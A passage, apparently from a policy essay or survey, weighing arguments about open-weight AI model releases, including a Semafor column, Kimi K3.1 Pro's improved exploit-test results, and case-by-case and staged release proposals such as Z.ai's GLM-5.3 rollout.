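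A Semafor column published a week after Kimi K3 came out takes a third view, that governments and companies should prepare for powerful models without guardrails. Its best argument is that nobody could enforce a ban, because one country's law does not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing. The columnist was also reassured that Chinese open models did not yet appear able to do much damage. That reassurance may not last, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out less than four months later, did far better than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test. Faster improvement makes preparation more important and leaves less time for it.

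Others would decide how openly to release each model individually. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers base this decision on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Toh and Jain would keep open weights for models used in teaching and for some research models, but not for the most capable systems. Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai gave wider access through an API, and finally it released the weights.

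This approach keeps most of the benefits of openness where the danger is small, and a staged release gives defenders some time with a model before attackers get it. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as demonstrated safety, and a good refusal rate is not enough to show that a capable open model is safe.
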